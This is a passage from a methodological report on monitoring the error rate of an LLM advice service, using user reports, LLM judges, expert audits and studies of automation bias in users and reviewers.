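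The operator can estimate the share of good answers by finding out from another source how many times as likely users are to rate a bad answer as a good one. If this factor is 2.5, the odds that an answer is good are 40/60 × 2.5, or 1.67 to 1, so 62.5% of the answers are good. But Morandi and Viswanathan treat any factor from 1.5 to 6 as typical, and over that range the same counts imply that between 50% and 80% of the answers are good.

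The researchers' informed model starts from two rough guesses: users rate 7% of good answers, and they rate bad answers 2.5 times as often. The first guess suits this simulation unusually well because 7% is the midpoint of the range used to generate the response rates. For a real service, the researchers suggest deriving both guesses from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts by assuming that half of all answers are good. In the example, this gives a factor of 60/40, or 1.5, and applying that factor to the same counts returns the assumed 50%. The researchers argue that the method is not circular, since the model treats the factor as uncertain. But the guess is still centred on a value derived from the assumed 50%, which is a poor starting point for a service where at least 90% of answers are right.

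When the researchers changed the users' habits, the informed model's interval contained the true share in all 50 repetitions, but the typical interval was 40 points wide and the estimate was too low 45 times. When users rated bad answers up to 30 times as often as good ones, the model was off by 13 points and the simple average by 43. When users rated both equally often, the model's correction made the estimate worse, with an error of 12.5 points compared with 2.5 for the simple average. An operator could not tell from the ratings which case applied. The basic and informed models predicted the observed counts about equally well, although their estimates differed by 18 points.

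About 30 random expert reviews would give an interval as narrow as the informed model's, without assumptions about users. Ratings corrected in this way can show that a simple average is far too pessimistic, but they are much too imprecise to detect a rise in the error rate from 4% to 6%.

Morandi and Viswanathan also propose alarms for changes over time. One compares the estimated quality of each topic in two periods, and others are triggered by shifts in the mix of topics or by questions that fit no known topic. They did not test any of these alarms, and the first could easily give a false alarm when only users' readiness to complain has changed.

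### Finding groups that report unusually often

Dai and colleagues address a narrower problem than estimating overall quality. Their sequential test looks for groups that send more reports than their share of users would explain. For each group, an imaginary gambler starts with £1 and repeatedly bets that the next report will come from that group. The odds are fair if the group's share of reports is a chosen multiple, such as twice, of its share of users. With 29 groups and a 10% limit on false alarms, the test raises an alarm when any gambler reaches £290. Testing many groups delays the alarm only slightly, because a gambler's money tends to grow exponentially when the bet is favourable.

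The researchers replayed real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, that reached the American vaccine reporting system in 2021 after covid vaccinations. At a multiple of two, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later medical studies confirmed that young men were at the highest risk. The order of the reports mattered somewhat. When the researchers shuffled them 100 times, the test raised an alarm within 100 reports in about 80 of the shuffles. The researchers chose to look at myocarditis with hindsight, though they point out that early case studies could have prompted the same search.

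Their second test used American mortgage applications from 2019. Nobody had filed reports about these, so the researchers simulated the reports. They defined harm as being refused a loan despite having low debts relative to income, and tried three reporting habits on 115 groups defined by sex, race and age. The table shows the average number of reports before the first alarm and the relative risk of the group identified.

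| Who reports a refusal | Reports at a multiple of 1.2 | Relative risk | Reports at a multiple of 1.8 | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with low debts | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused a loan | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants with high debts | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The least informative reports led to the fastest alarms, because the test counts reports whether or not they are justified. An early alarm of this kind is therefore a poor indication of how much harm there is. The problem was worse with a faster but only approximately valid test at a multiple of 1.6. When mostly applicants with high debts reported, this test raised an alarm after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it identified had a relative risk of only 1.05.

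For a service with well-defined subjects, the test could be fast. When the invented service's error rate for housing benefit rises to 14%, the subject's share of reports goes from 10% to 21%. With ten subjects, a 5% limit on false alarms, a multiple of 1.25 and the best possible stake, a gambler would need about 170 reports to detect this. Those would arrive in two days, while an audit of housing answers would take two and a half weeks. But the test compares each subject with the others, not with its own past. A subject that has always drawn many reports would set off an alarm in the first weeks, so an operator looking for a rise would have to replace each subject's share of answers in the test with its usual share of reports.

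### Adding machine labels to expert labels

In other simulations, the monitor receives a few expert labels and many cheap ones from an LLM judge. Zhang and colleagues extended Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor to include the judge's labels through the prediction-powered correction, and tested it in this setting.

Their main language-model test used Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model, to answer exam-style questions. At each step, the monitor received one answer with its true label and 15 answers with only a machine label. From step 200, the researchers mixed in questions that were too hard for the model. The average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The monitor raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 for the version that used only true labels.

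The judge therefore shortened the delay from about 250 steps to 220. Each step used one true label, so the judge saved about 30 of 530 expert labels, or 6%, but required about 7,500 machine labels. Reviewers at the invented service check 30 answers in about a day. The simulations generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a 5% limit would lengthen both delays. They also supplied true labels immediately, whereas real experts may take days.

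The gain depended on the judge. The researchers tested five judges, first giving each judge's marks full weight in the correction, then adjusting the weight according to how well recent marks had matched the true labels.

| Judge | Alarm with full weight (step) | Alarm with adjusted weight (step) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
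| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

The weakest judge was almost useless at full weight. With an adjusted weight, the strongest judge saved about 80 expert labels and cut the delay by roughly a third. All five judges are now old models, and a current one would probably mark such questions more accurately.

The correction also widens the range of possible estimates, which limits the gain. An expert's mark is either 0 (right) or 1 (wrong), but a corrected estimate can fall outside that range. If the expert marks the audited answer right, the judge marks it wrong, and the judge marks the other 15 answers right, the estimate for that step is 0 + 0 − 1, or −1. In the opposite case, it is 2. The monitor's guarantee has to allow for these extremes, so a range three times as wide makes its lower bound more cautious. Zhang and colleagues show that the judge speeds up the alarm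 only if its marks reduce the variance enough to make up for this. Giving those marks a smaller weight narrows the range, which is one reason why adjusting the weight helped with every judge.

They found similar gains with images. Visual noise pushed a classifier's average error rate past the limit at step 600. The alarm came at about step 760 with machine labels and step 800 without them.

### Choosing which answers the experts check

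A reviewer who finds three wrong answers about housing benefit will probably want to check more answers on that topic. This can find a weak spot quickly, but it makes an ordinary estimate of the error rate unreliable. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* describes a test that remains valid when reviewers choose answers this way. The operator sets a minimum accuracy that every sizeable group of answers should meet. The auditor can use all earlier marks to choose each answer, and a hypothetical gambler bets that it will be wrong, at odds that are fair if accuracy is exactly at the minimum. If every group meets the minimum, the gambler cannot win on average, however the auditor chooses the answers. Reaching £20 is therefore good evidence that some group falls short.

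In the experiments, a program acted as the auditor. After marking each answer, it retrained a model that predicted accuracy, then sampled from the group with the lowest predicted accuracy, as long as that group made up at least 5% of the answers. The researchers first planted faults of various sizes in the chemistry answers to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and repeated each audit 100 times. The program found the faults more often than sampling plans fixed in advance. An auditor who knew where the fault was needed only about 15 to 25 answers, so other evidence of a fault's location, such as a cluster of user reports, could save a lot of work.

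The second experiment used the language model that extracts information from clinical notes, with the minimum set at 83%. The program took the most samples from the least accurate categories, although it was not given any category's accuracy in advance.

These numbers are small only because the gaps between agreement and the minimum are large. With a minimum of 83%, the ideal bet reaches £20 after about 17 answers for a category with 58% agreement, but only after nearly 1,000 for a category with 80% agreement.

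The test can also pass a system, but the value of a pass depends on the auditor. In the GPQA experiment, the fixed sampling plans often passed a system with a planted fault because they took few samples from the faulty group. Since the auditor deliberately seeks out bad answers, the results don't show the overall error rate or whether a weakness is new.

An operator who wants an overall estimate can still choose answers selectively if it records each answer's chance of selection and weights the marks accordingly. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a program that adjusts these chances as labels come in. The program favors answers for which the human verdict is hardest to predict, but gives every answer some chance of selection. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two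 language models, it needed about 870 human labels to narrow the uncertainty to a range of ten percentage points, 21% fewer than the 1,100 needed by the best existing method.

In simulated data, where the researchers knew the true rate, the new method needed 620 labels and four others needed between 734 and 1,121. Choosing which answers people labeled accounted for only part of this difference. When the researchers kept their statistical method but selected answers at random, they needed only about a tenth more labels. They also tried two simpler selection rules. Sending people the answers the LLM judges were unsure about worked no better than random selection, and sending those the judges disagreed on worked clearly worse. The simulation made human ratings almost random on one item in five, and these were not the items the judges disagreed on most.

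All of these label counts are for intervals that stay valid however often the operator checks them, which requires more labels. A plain random audit that the operator evaluates only once needs at most 385 labels for an interval ten percentage points wide, fewer than any method in the comparison. Gao and colleagues also assume that the true error rate does not change. If it rises halfway through, their estimate blends the two periods, so the method is better suited to measuring a baseline than to detecting a rise.

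### How many expert labels an LLM judge saves

The number of labels saved by using a judge varies widely, and in some studies using one increases the number needed. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compared random audits with judge-assisted audits on 8,000 hard multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark and 1,000 from MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images. On each benchmark, eight language models marked one another's answers, giving 56 pairs of a judge and a model under test. The assisted audits used human labels to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity, then applied the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct for its marking errors.

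On MMLU-Pro, using the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only six of the 56 pairs. The best result came from GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, where a random audit needed 1.45 times as many labels as an audit using the judge. On MMMU-Pro, no judge reduced the number of labels. These results are somewhat optimistic because the calculation assumes that the operator can obtain right and wrong answers for the measurement in ideal proportions without paying people to find them.

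The audit that relied on Claude Sonnet 5 as a judge needed about four times as many human labels as a random audit, even though Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly. A judge that accepted every answer would have done almost as well, scoring 80.5%, because GPT-5.5 answered that share of the questions correctly.

The choice of correction explains much of this poor performance. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 as a judge accepted 84% of right answers but also 40% of wrong ones. At those rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction needs about four times as many labels as a random audit to reach the same precision. With the same judgments, the tuned prediction-powered estimate would reduce variance by 20%, so 200 human labels would give about as much precision as 250 without the judge. Choi and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence against the Rogan–Gladen correction than against judges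 in general.

They also tested a signal that takes almost no effort to collect, the confidence that a model states in its own answer. Most of the models were overconfident, but their more confident answers were usually more accurate, so stated confidence could still be used to divide answers into strata. In 5,000 simulated audits of 200 GPT-5.5 answers each, the typical error of the estimate was 2.46 percentage points when each stratum's share of the labels matched its share of the answers. A simple random sample would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so stratifying cut the variance by about a fifth. As with the invented service's strata, dividing the labels evenly among the strata was much worse, with a typical error of 4.56 points.

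Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, studied open-ended work such as case summaries, which lacks the definite answer key that makes multiple-choice questions easy to mark. They compared 33 judge configurations with 4,501 ratings from people who reported experience in the relevant occupation. These people found 61.1% of the AI responses acceptable, while the judges' acceptance rates ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%.

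Most of the judges could predict workers' preferences to some extent, but a simple statistical model based on the words in the response did nearly as well as the best judge. Recalibration removed most of the judges' average harshness or leniency, but their scores still explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings. At that level, combining the scores with 200 human labels gives about the same precision as 219 human labels alone, which is roughly the gain the invented service gets from its user reports. Lyu and Thompson likewise found at most small gains in precision when they combined judges' scores with human ratings.

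The ratings may explain some of the judge's weakness. Only one worker rated each response, and no judge can predict one person's idiosyncrasies. Experts marking benefits advice against a written standard should agree with one another more, which would make their marks easier to predict. An operator can check this by comparing the judge's marks with its own experts' past marks before counting on any saving.

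Lyu and Thompson also cite a proof by Dorner and colleagues that a judge no more accurate than the system it evaluates cannot reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This limit applies to an operator that uses the same language model to write and judge answers. A stronger judge can reduce the number further, as in the invented service, where the stricter judge made 200 audits as informative as 501.

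### Monitoring without expert labels

Some monitors use no new expert labels. They rely on labelled answers from before launch and track a substitute for errors, such as the system's own uncertainty. Any guaranteed limit on their false alarms depends on the assumption that the substitute will still track errors after the answers change.

One such monitor takes the share of answers that the substitute flags now and subtracts the share of right answers that it flagged by mistake before launch. According to Zhang and colleagues, the result is a valid minimum for the error rate only if mistaken flags have not since increased by more than the share of wrong answers that go unflagged.

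Suppose a label-free monitor at the invented service flags 6% of answers before launch, of which half are wrong, and misses another 1% that are also wrong. Users then start asking longer questions, which make the system less certain but no less accurate, and mistaken flags rise from 3% to 6% of answers. The monitor now flags 9% of answers but still subtracts only 3% for mistaken flags, so it estimates an error rate of at least 6% when the true rate is still 4%. An outdated page has the opposite effect, because the system gives wrong answers from it with full confidence and the monitor misses them.

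Only new expert labels can show whether the assumption still holds. The label-free monitor also performed badly in the image test where the error rate passed the limit at step 600. It raised no alarm during the run, while both monitors with true labels raised one well before the end.

### What the simulations leave out

In most of these studies, the inventors of a method tested it under conditions they chose. Even an independent simulation would be simpler than a live service in at least three ways.

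The first is how users report. Morandi and Viswanathan's simulated users never complain about a good answer, whereas 40% of the invented service's reports are about correct answers. Their users also rate 17% of answers, far above the 0.5% to 5% that the two researchers give as typical of real services. In Dai and colleagues' mortgage test, users' reporting habits stay the same throughout. No simulated user complains about an old answer after reading a news story about bad advice, and none takes part in an organised campaign of false reports.

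Simulations also usually treat the expert labels as perfect. They take these labels from benchmark answer keys or, for UltraFeedback, from another language model's scores. Suppose the hypothetical service's reviewers catch 90% of wrong answers and mark 2% of right ones wrong. If the true error rate rises from 4% to 8%, the rate they record rises from about 5.5% to 9.0%. Because the recorded baseline is higher and the increase is smaller, detecting the rise takes about 307 reviews by the sample-size formula instead of 190.

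Finally, a typical simulation contains a single fault, such as harder questions from step 200 or worse answers in chemistry. In a live service, several changes can happen at once and mask each other's effects. An update might remove 500 wrong answers a week on most subjects while an outdated page causes 500 more about housing benefit. The overall error rate would stay at 4%, so a random audit would show no increase. A redesign that causes errors may also hide the feedback button, reducing user reports.

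## Experiments on whether users and reviewers notice wrong advice

In the simulations, users complained at rates that the researchers chose, and the experts were usually infallible. Experiments with real people test both assumptions. They also help to explain why users report so few errors, since a report requires two steps:

share of errors reported = share noticed × share of noticed errors that users report

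The invented service's 15% reporting rate could mean that users notice 30% of wrong answers and report half of those, or that they notice 75% and report a fifth of those. The difference matters to an operator who wants more reports, because an easier feedback button doesn't help users report errors they haven't noticed.

### Users who cannot check the answer

People often ask for advice because they don't know the answer, which makes the advice hard for them to judge. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always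 disagreed with the student, on a question the student was unsure about.

Among students who learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that had always been right won the fifth argument 95% of the time, and the one that had been wrong in all four earlier ones won 61%. (About 40% of students would have switched by chance.) Among students who never learned the correct answers, the assistant's record made almost no difference, with figures of 90% and 89%.

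The students' ratings were not much more informative. On a seven-point scale of how often the assistant had been wrong, students without feedback gave the always-right assistant an average of 3.0 and gave both the half-wrong and always-wrong assistants 4.0. A service that went from half wrong to entirely wrong would therefore have received the same rating. Students who had seen the correct answers gave the three assistants average ratings of 3.0, 4.6 and 5.6, respectively.

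People notice some errors when they already know something about the subject. In the first conversation, about a question the student felt sure of, the assistant won 84% of its arguments for right answers and 57% of those for wrong ones. But confidence only partly protects people from wrong advice. In a later experiment, the always-wrong assistant talked 48% of students who got no feedback out of a correct answer they had held with about 95% confidence. It persuaded 16% when it stated the wrong answer without an argument.

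Wrong advice was hard to notice under these conditions because the assistant was trying to persuade and people tend to get these questions wrong. A benefits claimant also knows things the chatbot does not, such as their own rent.

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, ran an experiment much closer to the invented service. They gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles 45 difficult questions about food assistance. They showed 94 of them chatbot suggestions and varied the share that were correct from 53% to 100%. On questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, those who saw no suggestions were right 38% of the time. Seeing a wrong suggestion lowered this by 18 percentage points. Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions, where they cut accuracy by about two-thirds.

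The caseworkers also could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Their estimates of its accuracy had almost no correlation with its real accuracy (0.04). They said they followed about 70% of its suggestions, and their agreement did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. An operator who surveyed them would have learned very little about whether its chatbot was perfect or wrong nearly half the time.

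The experiment has two limits as evidence about monitoring. The researchers asked caseworkers not to look anything up, although some would do so at work. Each caseworker also used a single chatbot of constant quality, so the results do not show whether a regular user would notice a decline.

In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants searched for information with a chatbot. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to reach the right answer when the chatbot gave a wrong one. If the same holds for a live service, the users who trust it most will be among the least likely to report its errors.

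### Doctors who review AI drafts

Professional training helps less than one might expect. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to review, edit and "send". Four drafts contained serious errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them: a mistake in a drug's name, outdated advice on covid vaccination, missed signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

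Only five of the 20 physicians flagged the error in the child's case, a miss rate of 75%, and at least 13 missed each of the other three errors. One physician caught all four errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports an average miss rate of 66.6% across the four, so the rates for the other three must have been close to 65%.

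Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% of the physicians edited the draft but left the error in. An operator who counted edits as a sign of errors would have been misled both by these physicians and by those who changed nothing. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. The researchers suspect that the 14 sound drafts led the physicians to check less carefully. If so, users of a service with a 4% error rate would probably be even less vigilant, because they see 24 right answers for every wrong one.

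Citations can make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions alone, then showed them an AI system's answer with its sources and let them revise their own. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 decisions, the physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the AI, but in only eight of the 23 where they thought one did. The numbers are small, and physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been more inclined to see support in the sources, so the experiment does not prove that the citations changed their minds.

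It does suggest that a well-meant redesign could distort the count of reports. If the invented service added citations and users reported half as many of its errors, weekly reports would fall from 500 to 350. The operator might conclude that answers had improved even though the error rate was still 4%.

Teaching people about AI's weaknesses does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 14 points lower than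 those offered error-free ones. No group worked without AI, so part of that gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than the effect of bad advice.

The way a system presents its advice may matter more. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), participants used AI to choose the legal provision that applied to illegal online content. One interface used evaluative AI, which gives people evidence for and against the options instead of a recommendation. When the AI was wrong, people using this interface chose the right provision 28 percentage points more often than people who saw conventional explanations.

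### Noticing an error without reporting it

All these experiments required a response, so they measure whether people notice errors, not whether they would report them. A physician who corrects a draft has noticed the error, but at work would probably send the corrected message without reporting the mistake. The operator would then learn of it only by comparing the draft with the message sent. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiment also noticed a difference in accuracy without acting on it. Without feedback, they rated the always-wrong assistant as somewhat less accurate than the always-right one, yet followed its advice just as often.

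If users of the invented service noticed a third of all errors, as the 20 physicians did, a reporting share of 15% would mean that they reported fewer than half of the errors they noticed.

An operator can measure how often users notice wrong advice by asking a random sample of them whether the answer they just received was right, then having experts audit those same answers. Ten weeks of audits find about 80 wrong answers, and users report 12 of them unprompted. If users doubted 24 of the 80 when asked, they notice about 30% of errors and report half of those. Being asked may make users read more carefully, so 30% is probably too high.

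In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), experts scored material before they saw the AI's score. They often disagreed with a wrong AI score but rarely revised their own. Keeping their own score was usually the right response, so the low number of revisions is not clear evidence that people notice errors and do nothing.

### Errors that users see and LLM judges miss

Because users are not language models, they can notice errors that an automated check by a language model misses. In the planted-error experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, an LLM judge had trouble recognising repairs that a model could make only with a user's comment. The researchers also tested 1,000 comments from real conversations. The larger of their two models resolved the user's complaint in 70% of cases without the comment and 89% with it, and the smaller model did so in 26% and 53%. The researchers then gave the judge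 pairs of revisions in which only the one informed by the comment had resolved the complaint. The judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

The results from real conversations are less reliable than those from planted errors, because another language model decided whether each complaint had been resolved. That model agreed well with a human annotator on planted errors (Cohen's kappa of 0.81) but poorly on real complaints (0.24). Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may therefore be mistakes by the model that checked it.

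A further test, in which the larger model judged the smaller model's revisions, suggests why judges fail. The larger model chose the correct revision 88% of the time when it could have fixed the error without help, but 72% of the time when it would have needed the user's comment. A model that cannot fix an error is also worse at recognising the fix, so a judge is likely to be weakest on the errors that similar models make.

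Even when the simulated comment said only that the answer was wrong, the smaller model's repair rate rose from 49% to 60%, and the larger model's from 86% to 90%. These comments were always justified, which a real thumbs-down is not always.

An operator should therefore be wary of letting an LLM judge screen user reports before experts see them. Suppose the invented service screens its reports with the first judge described earlier, which has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. Of the week's 500 reports, the judge dismisses 190 of the 200 unjustified ones, which saves a lot of work, but it also dismisses 60 of the 300 justified ones. Nearly a quarter of the dismissed reports are about real errors, six times the rate in ordinary traffic. This assumes that the judge does as well on reported errors as on others, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results suggest that it may do worse.

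The judge is more useful among the 49,500 answers that nobody reported. It flags 1,360 of the 1,700 errors there, along with 2,390 right answers, so 36% of the answers it flags are wrong. Experts can sample these flagged answers and the dismissed reports separately, weighting the results as before.

### How often experts miss errors

Auditors make mistakes too, even though they have more time than a busy doctor and a written standard to apply. In Dong and colleagues' study, 12 people with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos on ten criteria, from one to five. They then saw an AI judge's score and reasons for each criterion and rated how much they agreed. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. The experts disagreed with 44% of these planted errors and with 10% of the sound scores. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

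This task differs from a routine audit. The experts were checking another judge's scores rather than answers to users' questions. Teaching quality is more a matter of opinion than eligibility for a benefit is. The researchers also removed planted errors that an expert could not have verified from the video alone. The 44% and 10% are therefore a warning about what can happen rather than a forecast for benefits advisers.

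Reviewers can do much better. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people checked speech-recognition notes. It also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. For example, a benefits adviser could easily approve an answer that is correct in every sentence but never mentions the exception that applies to the claimant.

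#### Agreement between experts

When experts disagree about an answer, at least one of them has probably made a mistake or understood the standard differently. Dong and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works with any number of raters. Before the experts saw the AI's scores, alpha was 0.38, far from perfect agreement. Experts in medicine or benefits law might agree more because they can consult guidelines or statutes, but an operator should measure agreement among its own reviewers, using its own standard.

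A low kappa is hard to interpret when errors are rare. Suppose two reviewers at the invented service each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, and make their mistakes independently. With an error rate of 4%, they will give the same mark to 93% of answers, but their kappa will be only 0.40. If half of all answers were wrong, their kappa would be 0.61. In the first case, most of their agreement comes from both marking right answers as right, which would often happen by chance. The operator therefore needs to know its reviewers' sensitivity and specificity to judge how good they are, because kappa alone is not enough.

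### What reviewers' mistakes do to an audit

The observed error rate combines the errors that reviewers catch with the right answers that they mark wrong. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, true error rates of 4% and 8% appear as follows:

at 4%: 0.04 × 0.80 + 0.96 × 0.03 = 6.1%

at 8%: 0.08 × 0.80 + 0.92 × 0.03 = 9.2%

In an ordinary week, the experts mark about twelve of 200 answers wrong, but nearly six of those are actually correct. When the true error rate doubles from 4% to 8%, the observed rate rises only by half, so the sample-size formula requires about 430 reviews instead of 190.

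| Sensitivity | Specificity | 4% appears as | 8% appears as | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 4.0% | 8.0% | 190 |
| 80% | 99% | 4.2% | 7.3% | 300 |
| 95% | 97% | 6.7% | 10.4% | 330 |
| 80% | 97% | 6.1% | 9.2% | 430 |
| 44% | 90% | 11.4% | 12.7% | 3,480 |

As with an LLM judge, specificity matters most. Raising it by two points saves more reviews than raising sensitivity by fifteen. An operator should therefore make sure its reviewers can justify marking an answer wrong, for example by naming the rule it breaks. The last row applies the figures from Dong and colleagues' experts. Reviewers like these would take 17 weeks to detect even a doubling of the error rate.

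#### The correction formula

The Rogan–Gladen formula corrects error rates measured by experts as well as by LLM judges. It subtracts the share of right answers marked wrong (here 3%) from the observed error rate, then divides the result by sensitivity + specificity − 1 (here 0.77). An observed rate of 6.08% becomes (0.0608 − 0.03) / 0.77, or 4%.

The correction depends on four assumptions:

- The operator knows the reviewers' sensitivity and specificity.
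- Both are the same for the audited answers as for the answers on which the operator measured them.
- Neither has changed since then.
- The two add up to more than 100%, so that a wrong answer is more likely than a right one to be marked wrong.

The first condition is harder to satisfy than it looks. Suppose the operator gives its reviewers 100 answers known to be right, and they mark three of them wrong. The estimated specificity is 97%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 91.5% to 99%. At the upper end, an observed rate of 6.1% corresponds to a true rate of 6.4%, but at the lower end the formula gives a negative number, which the operator would have to treat as zero.

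Correcting the estimate also does not speed up detection. The formula divides both the rise and its standard error by 0.77, so the operator still needs about 430 reviews. If reviewers make mistakes at a constant rate, the simplest way to detect a rise is to compare the uncorrected rates and use the correction only to estimate how many users received wrong answers.

### When the reviewers change and the system does not

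That simple comparison fails if the reviewers' habits change (reviewer drift). Suppose a new team joins the invented service and marks 6.2% of right answers wrong, compared with 3% before. The observed error rate climbs from 6.1% to 9.2%, as if the true rate had doubled, although the system gives the same answers as before. Drift can also happen without a change of staff, for instance if reviewers become stricter after reading about a scandal. Drift can hide a real rise too. If the true rate doubled to 8% while reviewers grew used to the system's typical mistakes and caught only about 41% of errors, the observed rate would stay at 6.1%.

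A change of standard has the same effect, but the operator knows when it happened. Suppose 2% of answers are accurate but omit an exception that matters to the user. If these count as wrong under a new standard, the error rate immediately rises from 4% to 6%. The new standard may well be better, but the operator has to re-mark a sample of old answers under it before comparing the two periods.

After an alarm, the operator can distinguish reviewer drift from a real rise in errors by having a panel of its most reliable experts recheck the answers marked wrong. In both examples of a jump to 9.2%, about 18 of the 200 audited answers are marked wrong. About 70% of those are really wrong if the system has deteriorated, but only about 35% if the reviewers have become stricter. Eighteen answers are usually enough to tell the two cases apart, so the check takes the panel perhaps an afternoon. It is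 less decisive when both the system and the reviewers have changed.

To catch drift before it causes an alarm, the operator can mix old answers into the weekly audit with their dates removed, preferably answers that several experts have already confirmed as right. By the sample-size formula, detecting an increase in mistaken marks from 3% to 6.2% takes about 230 of these answers. Collecting that many at 20 a week takes nearly three months, so this check is better suited to routine monitoring than to responding to an alarm.

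### Double review, blinding and planted cases

#### Double review

Having two people mark every answer uses up the budget quickly. The table compares three ways of organising the work, assuming reviewers have 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity and make their mistakes independently.

| Procedure | 4% appears as | 8% appears as | Answers needed | Total reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer per answer | 6.1% | 9.2% | 430 | 430 |
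| A second reviewer checks only answers marked wrong, and both must agree | 2.6% | 5.2% | 310 | 335 |
| Two reviewers mark every answer, and a third settles disagreements | 3.8% | 7.4% | 225 | 470 |

Checking only the answers marked wrong detects a rise with the fewest reviews. It removes nearly all the mistaken marks with about 25 extra reviews. It also misses more errors and so understates the error rate, but this does not matter for detection if the understatement is constant. Marking every answer twice gives the most accurate estimate but takes more reviews than no second marking. Those extra reviews are easier to justify for a baseline or a set of reference cases than for every weekly audit.

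The savings shrink if reviewers share the same blind spots. One of Dong and colleagues' videos placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. All twelve experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI judge spotted the error. A second reviewer with the same background would not have helped. For specialised topics, the second reviewer should have different expertise from the first.

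#### Blinding

Double review works only if the second reviewer forms an independent opinion. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's two candidate answers to a question did 17 points better when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they showed no significant gain and adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. An LLM judge's verdict or a colleague's mark may influence an auditor in the same way, so the operator should hide both, along with any user reports, until the auditor has recorded a mark. When a second reviewer checks answers marked wrong, the batch should include some that the first reviewer passed, so that the second reviewer can't tell what the first decided.

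Shared information can also make reviewers look more reliable than they are. When Dong and colleagues' experts saw the AI's scores, their agreement (alpha) rose from 0.38 to 0.50. Their scores also moved closer to the reference scores, but less so for references that the AI had not influenced. Experts who all lean towards the same opinion will agree more whether or not it is right, so an operator should measure agreement from blind scores.

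Reviewers who compare AI advice with human advice may guess which is which, even if the source is hidden. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which health professionals correctly identified 73% of AI-written replies to patients. Hiding the date and the system version is easier and more useful for detecting a rise in error rates, since a reviewer who knows that the system was just updated may look harder for errors.

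Auditors also have to read the answer under review, which may be persuasive. One precaution is to have them write down their own answer first, but this is not complete protection. Chanda and colleagues' physicians did this and still abandoned a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the AI was wrong. Looking up the rule independently, instead of checking only the sources the system cites, should help with the answers that misled those physicians most.

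#### Planted cases

To estimate reviewers' sensitivity and specificity, the operator can add answers to the audit that it already knows to be wrong or right, without telling the reviewers which they are. It has to exclude these answers when it calculates the service's error rate. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, the 95% interval for sensitivity is about 71% to 87%. At a 4% error rate, an ordinary audit would need 2,500 answers to contain 100 errors.

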